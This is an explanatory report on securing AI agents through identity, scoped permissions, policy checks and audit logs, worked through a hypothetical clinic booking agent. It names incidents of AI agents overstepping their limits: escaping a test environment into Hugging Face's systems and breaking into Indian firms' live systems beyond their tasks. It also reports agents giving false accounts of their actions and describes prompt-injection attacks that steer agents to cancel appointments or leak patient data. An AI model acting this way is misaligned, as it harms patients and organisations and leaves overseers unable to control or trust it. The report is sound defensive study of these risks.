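The best evidence comes from Okta, an identity company the attackers also targeted. Okta reported that someone tried and failed to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system, because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. It called this the most important control in preventing a breach. The same restriction would probably have protected other Drift customers, at least until the attackers found a way to send requests from Drift's own servers.

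Binding tokens to a key would have worked in a similar way if the attackers had been unable to reach the keys. But they were already inside Drift's cloud systems and would have taken any keys stored next to the tokens. Special hardware can hold a key so that software can use it but not copy it. With keys held this way, the attackers might have had to work through Drift's systems, where Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing them.

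Narrower permissions would have limited the loss even if the tokens had still worked. A chat agent that records potential customers has no obvious need to export years of support cases. Shorter-lived refresh tokens would have helped less, since the attackers could use new ones as long as they remained in Drift's systems.

Naming both the user and the agent in each token, as the clinic does, would have made little difference to this theft. Drift talked to website visitors and acted for the company as a whole, so there was no signed-in employee to name.

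### Distinct identities and a registry

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, with keys or certificates that no other agent uses. They recommend that organisations keep a trusted registry that links each identity to approved roles, and refuse access to any agent or key not listed there. Credentials for powerful actions should be available only when needed, and an agent should prove its identity again before each such action.

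The clinic's entry for its booking agent might name an owner and list the agent's purpose, model, tools and public key, the staff it may act for and a review date. The agencies also advise organisations to compare the registry regularly with the agents that are running. An unregistered agent may be an employee's experiment, or it may belong to an attacker. If a registered agent isn't running, somebody may have retired it and forgotten to close its accounts.

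A registry works only where agents have to show their own identity. If Priya gives her password to an unapproved agent, the clinic's systems identify it as a registered employee and let it in. Large organisations have trouble identifying even the agents they approve. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, as saying that the government has no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies.

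The agencies also say that an agent should not be able to change its own privileges, and that it should need approval to pass authority to another agent unless the grant has an expiry time and is recorded. Without these limits, a compromised booking agent could create a helper with the same access, and the helper might keep running after the clinic shut down the original.

### NIST's open questions

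The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which NIST opened for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It begins with a list of questions for reviewers, several of which concern points that the clinic's design simply assumes:

- Should an agent's identity stay fixed, or change with each task?
- Should it depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries?
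- How can an agent prove that it has authority for a specific action?
- How might it convey the intent behind the action?
- If an agent combines data from several sources, who decides how sensitive the result is, and whether the user may see it?

The last question matters even when every token is correct. Priya may be allowed to see a patient's appointments and, separately, a list of the conditions each doctor treats. An agent that combined the two could tell her the diagnosis.

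The proposed project covers agents inside organisations, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, at least initially. The clinic's booking agent would be in scope, but an unknown agent writing to the clinic on a patient's behalf would not.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), an advance notice for a conference talk, reports more than 600 formal responses. In one of them, SpruceID, a company that sells digital identity software, argued that an agent should have a lasting identity tied to its organisation but temporary permissions specific to a task. This matches the clinic's design, in which the agent keeps its name but needs a new token for each job.

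SpruceID also objected that agents' current use of OAuth relies heavily on people approving each interaction, which would be hard to scale. NIST shares the concern about constant approvals, but OAuth does not require a person to approve every action. For example, the clinic's token service can issue Priya's tokens under rules set in advance. SpruceID proposed that NIST build a demonstration comparing OAuth with signed digital credentials that list an agent's permissions. This would be useful because neither side has published a direct comparison of security and running costs.

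In its August post, NIST concluded from the comments that many problems with agents are old ones, such as shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive access. It argued that organisations can already issue short-lived, narrowly limited tokens with existing standards, although those standards need further development. The OpenID Foundation (2026), responding to a separate NIST request about agent security, was more cautious and described a mismatch between the detailed access decisions that agents and their users expect and the identity systems that organisations have in place. Both views can be right, because a standard may exist for years before most products support it.

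NIST followed up on 27 October with a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". The page offers a summary of the comments and an online hub, and invites feedback on a rolling basis. The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, intends eventually to publish a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products, but until then organisations have to put the pieces together themselves.

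Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the IETF, an internet standards group, and asks what such identification means for the people agents act for. If the clinic sent Priya's name to every hospital website the agent visited, outsiders could build a record of her working day. The token service could instead give each outside organisation a different code for her, which only the clinic could trace back to her.

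### A valid token in an injected agent

Suppose Priya asks the agent to deal with the morning's e-mails, and one of them contains hidden instructions to cancel another patient's appointment to free up a slot. The agent requests a token for the cancellation. Priya has signed in, the clinic has registered the agent, and receptionists may cancel appointments, so the token service issues one. Every field in the token is accurate, but Priya never wanted the cancellation.

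Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the identity systems now being built for agents on the web can show who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. NIST's paper contemplates asking the agent to state its intent, but the statement would come from the same model that the attacker had influenced, and that model could describe the cancellation as a routine request from the patient.

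Identity controls can still reduce the damage. SpruceID compares prompt injection to holding a photograph up to a face scanner. Designers of such scanners expect some attempts to succeed, so they use more than one check. If the clinic's software sets the patient's number itself, as it does for row-level security, the token service will refuse to issue a token for any other patient. Sorting an inbox is harder to secure because Priya has not chosen a patient, so the agent has to work out from the e-mails whose appointment to change.

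## How can an agent's permissions be limited when its tasks cannot be predicted?

When Priya asks the agent to handle the morning's e-mails, nobody knows which records it will need until it has read the messages. Least privilege assumes that someone can describe a program's task in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it works.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes the further difficulty that anything the agent reads can widen its task. A patient's e-mail may give the agent a good reason to open another record, but an attacker's e-mail can give an equally convincing one. Fixed permissions will therefore block some legitimate work, but granting whatever the agent asks for will not stop an attacker.

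### Fixed roles

The simplest answer is to give the agent a narrow, fixed role. The clinic's "booking" role might let the agent read names, contact details and appointments, change appointment times, and e-mail patients at the addresses on their records. Without access to test results, the agent could not leak them, whatever text it had read.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains why most organisations limit permissions only by role. Separate permissions for each task have been the ideal since the 1970s, but nobody could keep changing an employee's access every few minutes. A role therefore has to cover everything its holder might do in a day. The booking role still covers all 40,000 patients because any of them might write in.

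Roles also tend to gain permissions over time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 16 of 21 systems let people configure what an agent may access, and that these settings drift only towards more access.

### From 40,000 records to one

The booking agent can read, change and send every record, which gives it a blast radius of 120,000 combinations of a record and an action. The clinic could limit the agent to the records of the 120 patients with an appointment that day, or to those of the one patient in the current request.

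| Access | Records | Combinations | Work that becomes impossible |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Every patient | 40,000 | 120,000 | None |
| Today's appointments | 120 | 360 | Booking for anyone not on today's list, or searching the waiting list |
| Current patient | 1 | 3 | Searching the waiting list, swapping two patients, or booking a family together |

Limiting the agent to the day's list removes 99.7% of the combinations. The agent can still send reminders and answer questions about that day's visits. It can also move a patient to next week if the clinic shows it which slots are free without showing who booked the others. But it can't help someone who writes to make a new booking, so this limit suits a reminder agent better than a booking agent.

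Limiting the agent to one patient's record at a time avoids the need to predict its tasks, because the same limit works for any patient. The agent can then no longer do tasks that compare patients, such as deciding who should get a cancelled slot. Ordinary software could offer the slot to the next person on the waiting list, and staff could handle requests that involve several family members. Software also has to match each e-mail to a patient before the agent gets the record, and pass uncertain matches to a receptionist.

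These figures describe the agent's reach at one moment. Over a day it might handle 120 patients, and an attacker who controlled it throughout could reach each of them in turn. The clinic can reduce this risk by clearing the agent's context after every task, so that an instruction hidden in one patient's e-mail is gone before the agent opens the next record. The limit would offer little protection if the agent could start new tasks itself.

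### Permissions for each task

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to an agent's current task and adjusting them as the task changes. This is more practical for agents than for employees because an agent receives its task as text, which software can process immediately. The main difficulty is translating that text into the right permissions.

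Priya's click on a patient's record is the most reliable guide, since nobody who writes to the inbox can influence it. For requests in ordinary language, many research systems use a model to write the permissions. In Zheng and colleagues' system, a model writes a short-lived "lease", and fixed software checks it before the agent can do anything with lasting effects. However, *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it did not. Telling the model to be stricter would fix only the granting of unneeded permissions.

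*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a manipulated request can produce broader permissions than the user intended. It recommends judging such systems by how many attacks they stop, how often they refuse legitimate actions, and how much work they make for users.

*Trident* (2026) deals with details that emerge only during the task. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice whose payee is named only in an e-mail. Before the agent reads the e-mail, a model picks a template that allows one payment to a supplier already on file, up to a set amount. The software later fills in the account from the company's supplier records. The model can choose or narrow a template, but it can't write or widen one. The clinic could have a template for moving one existing patient's appointment. A malicious e-mail might then get the agent to move an appointment, but it could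 not get the agent to export the patient list.

Agents don't reliably limit their own permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time, although a tool with fewer privileges would have done the job.

### Checking every tool call

In a policy check, software outside the model decides whether a particular tool call is allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a central service make this decision for every request, so that an agent cannot rely on an approval stored at start-up.

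Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that combines such checks with permissions that change during the task:

1. A model reads the user's request and writes rules that name the permitted tools and the permitted details of each call.
2. Fixed software compares every tool call with the rules and blocks any call that matches none of them.
3. After each tool result, the model may propose new rules.
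4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, works out whether the new rules would allow anything that the old ones did not.
5. If not, the new rules take effect at once. If so, they need approval.

Suppose Priya asks the agent to answer a patient's booking e-mail. At first, the rules allow it only to read that message. Opening the patient's appointments requires an expansion of the rules, which Priya approves. Once the agent has the patient's address, the rules narrow so that it can write only to him. If the e-mail also contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model might propose a rule allowing that, but the solver will identify the rule as another expansion and the software will ask Priya to approve it.

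Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and plants malicious instructions in the data. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of rule changes expanded the agent's permissions, so a person would have had few expansions to approve.

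The tests simulated a careless user who approved every expansion, so the results did not depend on careful review. They came mostly from the model's good judgement in writing rules, because the guarantee that access cannot grow without approval does little when every request is approved. When a person reviewed all the rules, no attack succeeded.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of its rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. Progent also doesn't prevent attacks that change only what the agent says. For example, an injected instruction could make the clinic's agent tell the right patient, at the right address, to eat breakfast before an operation.

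Hand-written rules can work well in a setting that their writers understand. *LivePI* (2026) added seven custom rules to a set of standard ones, and no attack in its tests succeeded. On 123 ordinary tasks, the defence's review rate was 0.89% and its block rate was 0.11%. But the researchers wrote the seven rules for the same environment they tested, so another organisation should not expect the same result from its first attempt.

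### Separate agents for reading and acting

The six agencies also recommend dividing work between roles such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". At the clinic, the Reader would open e-mails but be unable to change or send anything, while the Actuator would change appointments but never see an e-mail.

The Reader could send the Actuator a form instead of a note, to keep an attacker's instructions from passing between them. The form would contain only a date and a type of request chosen from a fixed list. A malicious e-mail could still make the Reader enter the wrong date, but the form would have no field for requesting 40,000 records.

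Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea in CaMeL (2025), building on a 2023 proposal by Willison for two separate models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program and fills in those details. For a request to move an appointment, the program might read the message, extract the preferred date, find a free slot, move the sender's appointment and confirm it. The planning model writes the program before the system opens the message, so the message can't add a step.

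The message can still change a detail that the program uses. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. The clinic could require every e-mail's recipient to come from the patient's record, never from a message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which can permit or forbid e-mail but cannot distinguish an ordinary e-mail from one that carries stolen data.

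A program planned entirely in advance can handle a problem, such as no slot being free, only if the planning model included an alternative for it. If Priya asked the agent to do whatever each patient's e-mail requested, the planning model could not plan any specific actions in advance.

### Tracking where data came from

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds counts as untrusted. The other lists who may read it, and anything derived from two sources is open only to people on both lists. For example, if Priya, a doctor and the billing office may read one file, and Priya, the doctor and a nurse may read another, the label on a summary of both is:

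{Priya, doctor, billing} ∩ {Priya, doctor, nurse} = {Priya, doctor}

Fixed software applies two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as cancelling an appointment, only if it decided to do so before untrusted text entered its context. It may send data only to people allowed to read that data. Some tools require only one of these conditions to be met.

The first rule would stop the agent from doing much after reading its first e-mail, so FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model. The model sees only a name for the text, such as "message 1", and can pass the text to a tool without reading it. It can also have a separate model answer a question about the message, such as whether the patient wants to cancel. The answer can only be yes or no, which leaves an attacker almost no room for instructions. The planning model can open the full text if necessary, but it then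 loses its sensitive permissions for the rest of the task.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Against an unprotected agent, 152 attacks succeeded, compared with none against FIDES. When they kept the labels but switched off the rules, 21 attacks succeeded, so most of the protection came from hiding the text and the rest from enforcing the rules.

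Without any attack, FIDES completed between 41% and 59% of tasks, depending on the setting, while the unprotected agent completed between 70% and 99%. Some failures were by design, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. A stronger model made fewer avoidable mistakes, raising completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it meant that no attack came through a field they had labelled as trusted. A clinic would have to guess which fields a stranger could influence. It would probably think of the body of an e-mail, but it might forget the "reason for visit" box that patients fill in online.

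### The systems of 2026

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a successor to FIDES. In FIDES, the planning model is not given the rules and may open a message unnecessarily. Prudentia gives the model the rules and requires it to justify opening anything untrusted. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole message. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, the user can approve the e-mail once instead of ten separate actions.

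Without human help, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. It also needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. The tests involved no attacks and assumed that users approved every request, so they measured how often the agent interrupted people, not how well they decided. Vouching for a whole message also makes a single decision more consequential, since a hidden instruction in an approved e-mail could then direct all the later steps.

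*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. This is harder because the planning model must prepare for pop-ups, slow pages and missing buttons that it will never see. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could not add steps to a program, but they could steer the agent down a branch it already contained by disguising something on a page, such as making an advertisement look like a cookie notice.

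*CapLite* (2026) describes a defence for small models, which often fail to write the programs that CaMeL needs. Software checks the destination of every read, and the agent can use an identifier, such as an account number, only if the user's request contains it. None of 13,935 attacks on 15 models succeeded.

| Defence | Tested by | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
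|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | 152, none | 70–99%, 41–59% |
| CaMeL | *CapLite* | 16.9%, 0.04% | 50%, 27% |
| CapLite | *CapLite* | 16.9%, none | 50%, 29% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models and attacks differed. Three of the four come from the defence's own developers, while CaMeL's comes from a competing project. That project measured 6.3% attack success for Progent, well above the figure from Progent's own developers, but it used much weaker models.

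### Why low attack rates can mislead

A defence that blocked every tool call would reduce the attack success rate to zero but make the agent useless. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in CaMeL. Only about 1% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only about 13% of its tasks, even when it was not under attack. The study's researchers wrote CaMeL's rules themselves, and better rules might have let the agent complete more tasks.

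Testing with old attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) ran a selection of existing test cases on a recent model, and none of the attacks succeeded, even without a defence. On newly written cases, 17.5% succeeded against the undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL. A detector called PromptArmor let through 7.5% of the attacks but kept task completion at 90%, so an organisation that would lose little from a successful attack might reasonably prefer it.

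An attacker who knows about a defence can adapt attacks to get around it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* notes that such adaptive attacks have raised success rates from near zero to more than 90% against defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist malicious text. In the paper's own test against Progent, an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard one. This fits the view that fixed checks outside the model are harder for malicious text to get past. But the paper tested only one hand-made adaptive attack on one weak model, and it warns that the attack's low success rate may reflect a poor attack as much as a good defence.

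In the same tests, Progent reduced the agent's performance much more than its developers had reported. Task completion fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in the messaging setting and from 56.3% to 28.5% in the office setting, and the protected agent called a model about 15 times as often as the unprotected one.

*INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and CaMeL's central idea to agents that type commands into a computer, and found almost no benefit. Nine of ten comparisons showed no clear change in attack success. In the tenth, attacks succeeded more often with Progent (27.1%) than without it (6.5%). The researchers tested simplified versions and do not extend their conclusion to the originals. The defences may have helped little because a typed command can do almost anything, so a rule about commands restricts an agent less precisely than a rule about a tool that only moves appointments. If so, the clinic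 would get more from these defences by giving its agent a few specific tools.

### Human approval

In all of these systems, the rules leave some actions undecided, and many of the systems refer those actions to a person for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and the company replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

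Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, and might have been more careful at their own jobs. But in everyday use, too, users approve 97% of individual requests. The automatic check is itself a model and makes mistakes. In tests with synthetic attacks, partly by the safety company Apollo Research, it still missed 7% after improvements.

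Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for a whole task. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often does not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) similarly notes that the information needed to judge whether to approve an action may lie outside the action itself. At the clinic, Priya would have a reason to stop if the prompt read "Send patient 1842's referral letter to an address that is not on his record" instead of "Send attachment?", which tells her almost nothing.

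NIST warns that agents which ask for permission too often train people to click "allow". It compares this to attacks in which criminals send someone login requests until the person accepts one to make them stop. Tracking data can reduce the number of requests. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a system that tracks data through typed commands and asks for approval only when data is about to go somewhere unsafe. In 39 of 45 runs in which an attack reached the model, the first approval request concerned the attack. However, the system still depends on someone answering. When the researchers refused every request, completion of one set of tasks fell from 88.2% to 58.8%.

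The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They suggest requiring approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. The clinic could require Priya's approval for any change that affects several patients, as well as for attachments and new addresses. If that produced three requests a day instead of three hundred, she would have time to read them.

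### Should agents do sensitive work at all?

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this advice rules out the clinic's booking agent, however narrow its permissions, because appointments are health data. The agencies argue that until standards and tests mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly. They also suggest considering simpler solutions. For the clinic, an online calendar would let many patients book for themselves without a language model.

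In a July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and expand an agent's privileges as confidence grows. It was responding to an OpenAI test in which models, with their usual safeguards off, exploited an unknown software flaw, left the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is a good reason for caution even with well-designed permissions, because they limit an agent only as long as the software enforcing them works.

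*AI Agents Security*, a blog post for software developers, takes the opposing view that an agent can safely handle private data if it has exactly the rights of the user it represents. In an online shop, the agent would go through the same checks as the website. It could add items to the customer's basket and read the customer's invoices, which are sensitive but already visible to the customer. If the customer persuaded the agent to request a neighbour's orders, the shop's software would reject the request.

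Commenters on the post raised two objections. An agent that reads other customers' reviews can follow instructions in them and spend the user's money. A user may also work inside the organisation, and the agent then inherits much wider access. The author accepts that individual users remain at risk, but argues that harm to one customer is less serious than harm to the whole system.

Limiting an agent to its user's own rights works well for customers but poorly for staff, whose agents need the narrower limits for each task. At the clinic, an agent acting for a patient could reach only that patient's record, so its blast radius would be three combinations. An agent acting for Priya could reach every record she can open. If she can open all 40,000, the rule does not narrow the agent's access to records.

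The agencies' rule has a different weakness, because a task's sensitivity is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do. Looking up bus routes is dangerous if the same agent can read medical records. A booking agent confined to one patient, a few fixed tools and the address on file could do less harm than a "low-risk" assistant with unrestricted access to a mailbox. However, an organisation can follow the rule without having to configure anything correctly. A small clinic with no security staff would be wise to follow it, but a hospital group that can enforce and test limits for each task has a reasonable case for giving agents more sensitive tasks.

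Neither position fully protects data that becomes sensitive when an agent combines it, such as a patient's appointments and the conditions each doctor treats. Giving the agent only Priya's rights does not help, because she has the right to see both. FIDES's reader labels do not help either, because she is on both lists and so also on the list for the combination. The clinic would have to identify such pairs itself and keep them out of the same task. The agent could then no longer suggest which doctor a new patient should see, so a receptionist would have to.

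## What must be logged, and can the record be trusted?

Narrow permissions limit what a compromised agent can do, but the clinic still needs an audit log to find out what happened. An audit log is a protected record of who did what, when, to which data and on whose authority. Without one, the clinic may have to treat every patient whose records the agent could reach as a possible victim.

### What an investigator has to reconstruct

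Suppose the clinic learns on a Monday afternoon that its booking agent sent an attachment to a stranger that morning. An investigator would have several questions:

- Which agent acted, and which version of its model, instructions and tools was running?
- For whom was it acting?
- What had it read before it acted?
- Which tool calls did it make, and with what details?
- What data came back, and about which patients?
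- Which policy check allowed each call, and under which rule?

The cause of an agent's action may lie in an e-mail or web page, so reading the agent's code will not answer all of these questions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, in a form people can read. They also recommend logging every change to an agent's identity and privileges. The project proposed by Booth and colleagues would track, among other things, the origin of prompts and data.

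The result of the policy check helps the clinic decide what to repair. If a rule allowed the e-mail, the rule was too loose. If the log contains no check, the agent could bypass the rules when sending e-mail.

### A poor entry and a good one

In this invented incident, Priya had asked the agent to deal with the morning's e-mails. One of them came from a stranger and contained hidden instructions. The agent looked up patients called Khan and e-mailed some of their details to an outside address. A poor log might contain only this:

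```
2026-11-09 09:02  reporting-service  database query  success
2026-11-09 09:03  booking-inbox      e-mail sent     success
```

The agent shares its database account with the reporting software, so the first line does not show which program ran the query. Neither line identifies a patient or the recipient. The account can read all 40,000 records, so the clinic cannot rule out any patient.

A good log would link the two calls and describe each one:

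| Field | Database query | E-mail |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:02:14 | 09:03:05 |
| Task and step | Task 5107, step 4 | Task 5107, step 6 |
| Agent | Booking agent, copy 2, version 31 | Booking agent, copy 2, version 31 |
| Acting for | Priya, with token b83e | Priya, with token c19f |
| Read beforehand | Priya's request; message 7731, from an outside sender | The same, plus the records from step 4 |
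| Request | Name, phone and next appointment of patients called Khan | One attachment to an address on no patient's record |
| Result | 12 records, with a code for each patient | Sent; copy of attachment in the sealed archive |
| Policy check | Allowed by rule 12 | Allowed by rule 20 |

The investigator can now see that the query returned records for 12 patients. The archived attachment contains the details of three of them, so the number of patients who may need notifying has fallen from 40,000 to three.

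The investigator can exclude the other nine patients only if the log covers every call the agent made after the query. Their details were still in the agent's context, and a web request a minute later could have sent them out. The clinic also has to check whether message 7731 entered any other task.

A log helps much less if it records how much data was sent but not whose. Suppose the poor log had included the attachment's size, 20 kilobytes. If a name and phone number take about 30 bytes, the file could hold details for roughly 670 patients, or more if the agent compressed it. The clinic would know that most patients were safe, but not which ones, so it might still have to notify all 40,000.

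### Why a log can mislead

A completely accurate log can still mislead an investigator. In the good entry, the agent has a valid identity, Priya's authority and the approval of two rules. Only the outside message and the unfamiliar address suggest that anything was wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that detection software usually learns a pattern of normal behaviour. An attacker who acts through a trusted agent can stay within that pattern until something clearly abnormal happens.

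Tools can also act outside the system the organisation monitors. If a supplier runs the clinic's web browser tool, the clinic's log may show that the agent asked for a page, while the supplier's log holds the addresses the tool contacted. A faulty tool could leak data without leaving a trace in the clinic's records. The clinic's contract should therefore require the supplier to provide those logs quickly after an incident.

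When several agents share a task, each may keep a separate log. The agencies describe a hypothetical case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents together approve a payment or update a record, and the result is wrong. Each agent handled only part of the work, so nobody can easily tell which one caused the error. An agent may also create helpers that its operators never see. The agencies recommend a single log for all exchanges between agents. At the clinic, every agent and tool could attach the same task number, 5107, to its entries so an investigator could put them in order.

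Complete logs can become too large to use. An agent's software sends the accumulated context to the model in every round, so a log that stores the whole context each time contains many copies of the same text. If each round adds 2,000 words, a task of 20 rounds produces 40,000 words of new text but a log of 420,000 words. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by number avoids the repetition without losing any text.

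The model's own account of its reasons is also weak evidence. It may help an investigator decide where to look, but models can give false accounts, as Replit's agent did, and an attacker's instructions may have influenced the account. According to the joint guidance, some systems have also misrepresented their actions.

An agent's decisions can vary between runs, so a successful rerun of a task doesn't show that the first run went well.

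The model's explanation is more useful when compared with the other records. The guidance recommends software that flags differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. If the clinic's agent reported confirming one appointment, but the mail server recorded an attachment sent to a stranger, the mismatch would be a reason to investigate, and the mail server's record should carry more weight than the agent's report.

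### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot normally creates an audit record when it uses a file to answer an employee's question. In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot sometimes used a file without the log showing this. He discovered the problem by accident while testing a Pistachio feature that relied on the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives his account.

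An employee preparing to join a competitor could have used the gap to read files without leaving a proper record. The gap could also occur by accident, so Korman concluded that the logs of organisations using Copilot before 18 August 2025 were probably incomplete.

Descriptions of the gap vary slightly. Korman calls the log empty and heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) places the gap in the contents of the records for files stored in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's file-sharing service. An investigator might therefore have been able to see that an employee had used Copilot, but not which file Copilot had read. A clinic would need the file's name to work out whose data was exposed.

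Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. By 10 July he had noticed a change in Copilot's behaviour, and Microsoft told him that it would release the full fix on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem a year earlier.

In replies that Korman quotes, Microsoft told him that it would not issue a CVE, a public reference number for a software flaw, because the fix would reach customers automatically. On 14 August it told him that it had no plans to tell customers. Korman accepts that withholding the CVE was consistent with Microsoft's policy, but he disagrees with the policy. His objection is strong because an automatic fix doesn't repair past records, and a customer who doesn't know about the gap may rely on an old log in an investigation or a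 lawsuit.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes that nobody had reported direct harm. This is weak reassurance, because the records that would have shown any harm are missing.

In a separate case, Datadog Security Labs, part of a monitoring company, reported that some changes to agents' settings in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, did not produce the log events described in Microsoft's documentation. Such a gap could hide a change to what an agent is allowed to do. Microsoft's *MC1169075* (2025), a notice to customers, announced that from late October 2025 the company's audit logs would by default include administrators' actions on Copilot agents, such as deploying or updating them.

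Organisations can look for such gaps themselves. The clinic could create a record for an invented patient, have the agent open it every night, and check that the expected entry appears in the log. It could also compare logs from separate systems. If the database recorded 214 queries from the agent's account yesterday and the agent's own software recorded 213, one entry is missing. The six agencies similarly recommend several independent monitoring systems that check one another.

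### India's warning about undetected access

In the Copilot case the record was incomplete, but even a complete record has little value if nobody notices what is in it. On 15 October 2026, CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, issued a warning, listed among its *Advisories*, that describes intrusions by AI agents, all of which went entirely unnoticed.

Some of these agents belonged to AI companies that were testing their models on the internet. The agents went beyond their assigned tasks, reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. None of the organisations detected the access. They learned of it because the AI companies reviewed their own records and reported it.

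The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) describes CERT-In's warning as India's first official account of this kind, and notes that CERT-In named neither the AI companies nor the victims. The article also reports that OpenAI apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian government website.

The agents got in using credentials and connection settings exposed in public code or application configurations, and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. A login with a genuine credential looks like ordinary use, which may partly explain why nobody noticed. An intrusion can go undetected because the victim's systems recorded nothing, which calls for better logging, or because nobody examined the records, which calls for alerts.

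The AI companies could reconstruct the events because they had records of their agents' actions. Their disclosures exclude any cases they missed or chose not to report, so the total number of such intrusions is unknown.

CERT-In also investigated criminals who used freely available agent software to break into Indian organisations for money. These attacks took a few hours from entry to final damage, while earlier ones had taken days. Victims that did not clean up fully were attacked again within days, on a larger scale. A clinic that read its logs once a week would discover such an attack long after it had finished. CERT-In adds that the agents exploited conventional weaknesses.

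### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An attacker who controls an agent has a reason to alter the logs, so the six agencies recommend isolating agents in environments from which they cannot write to the logs.

At the clinic, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, not the model, would write the log entries. It would send each entry to a separate computer, using an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The agent would have no tool that reaches that computer. Administrators of the booking system should not also administer the log, or one stolen password would give an attacker access to both.

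A tamper-evident record makes changes visible afterwards. One common method uses digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a piece of text. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different code. Each new entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

fingerprint of entry 501 = H(entry 501 + fingerprint of entry 500)

H is the fixed calculation that produces each fingerprint. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An attacker who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the clinic should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation. The recalculated chain would then fail to match the outside copy.

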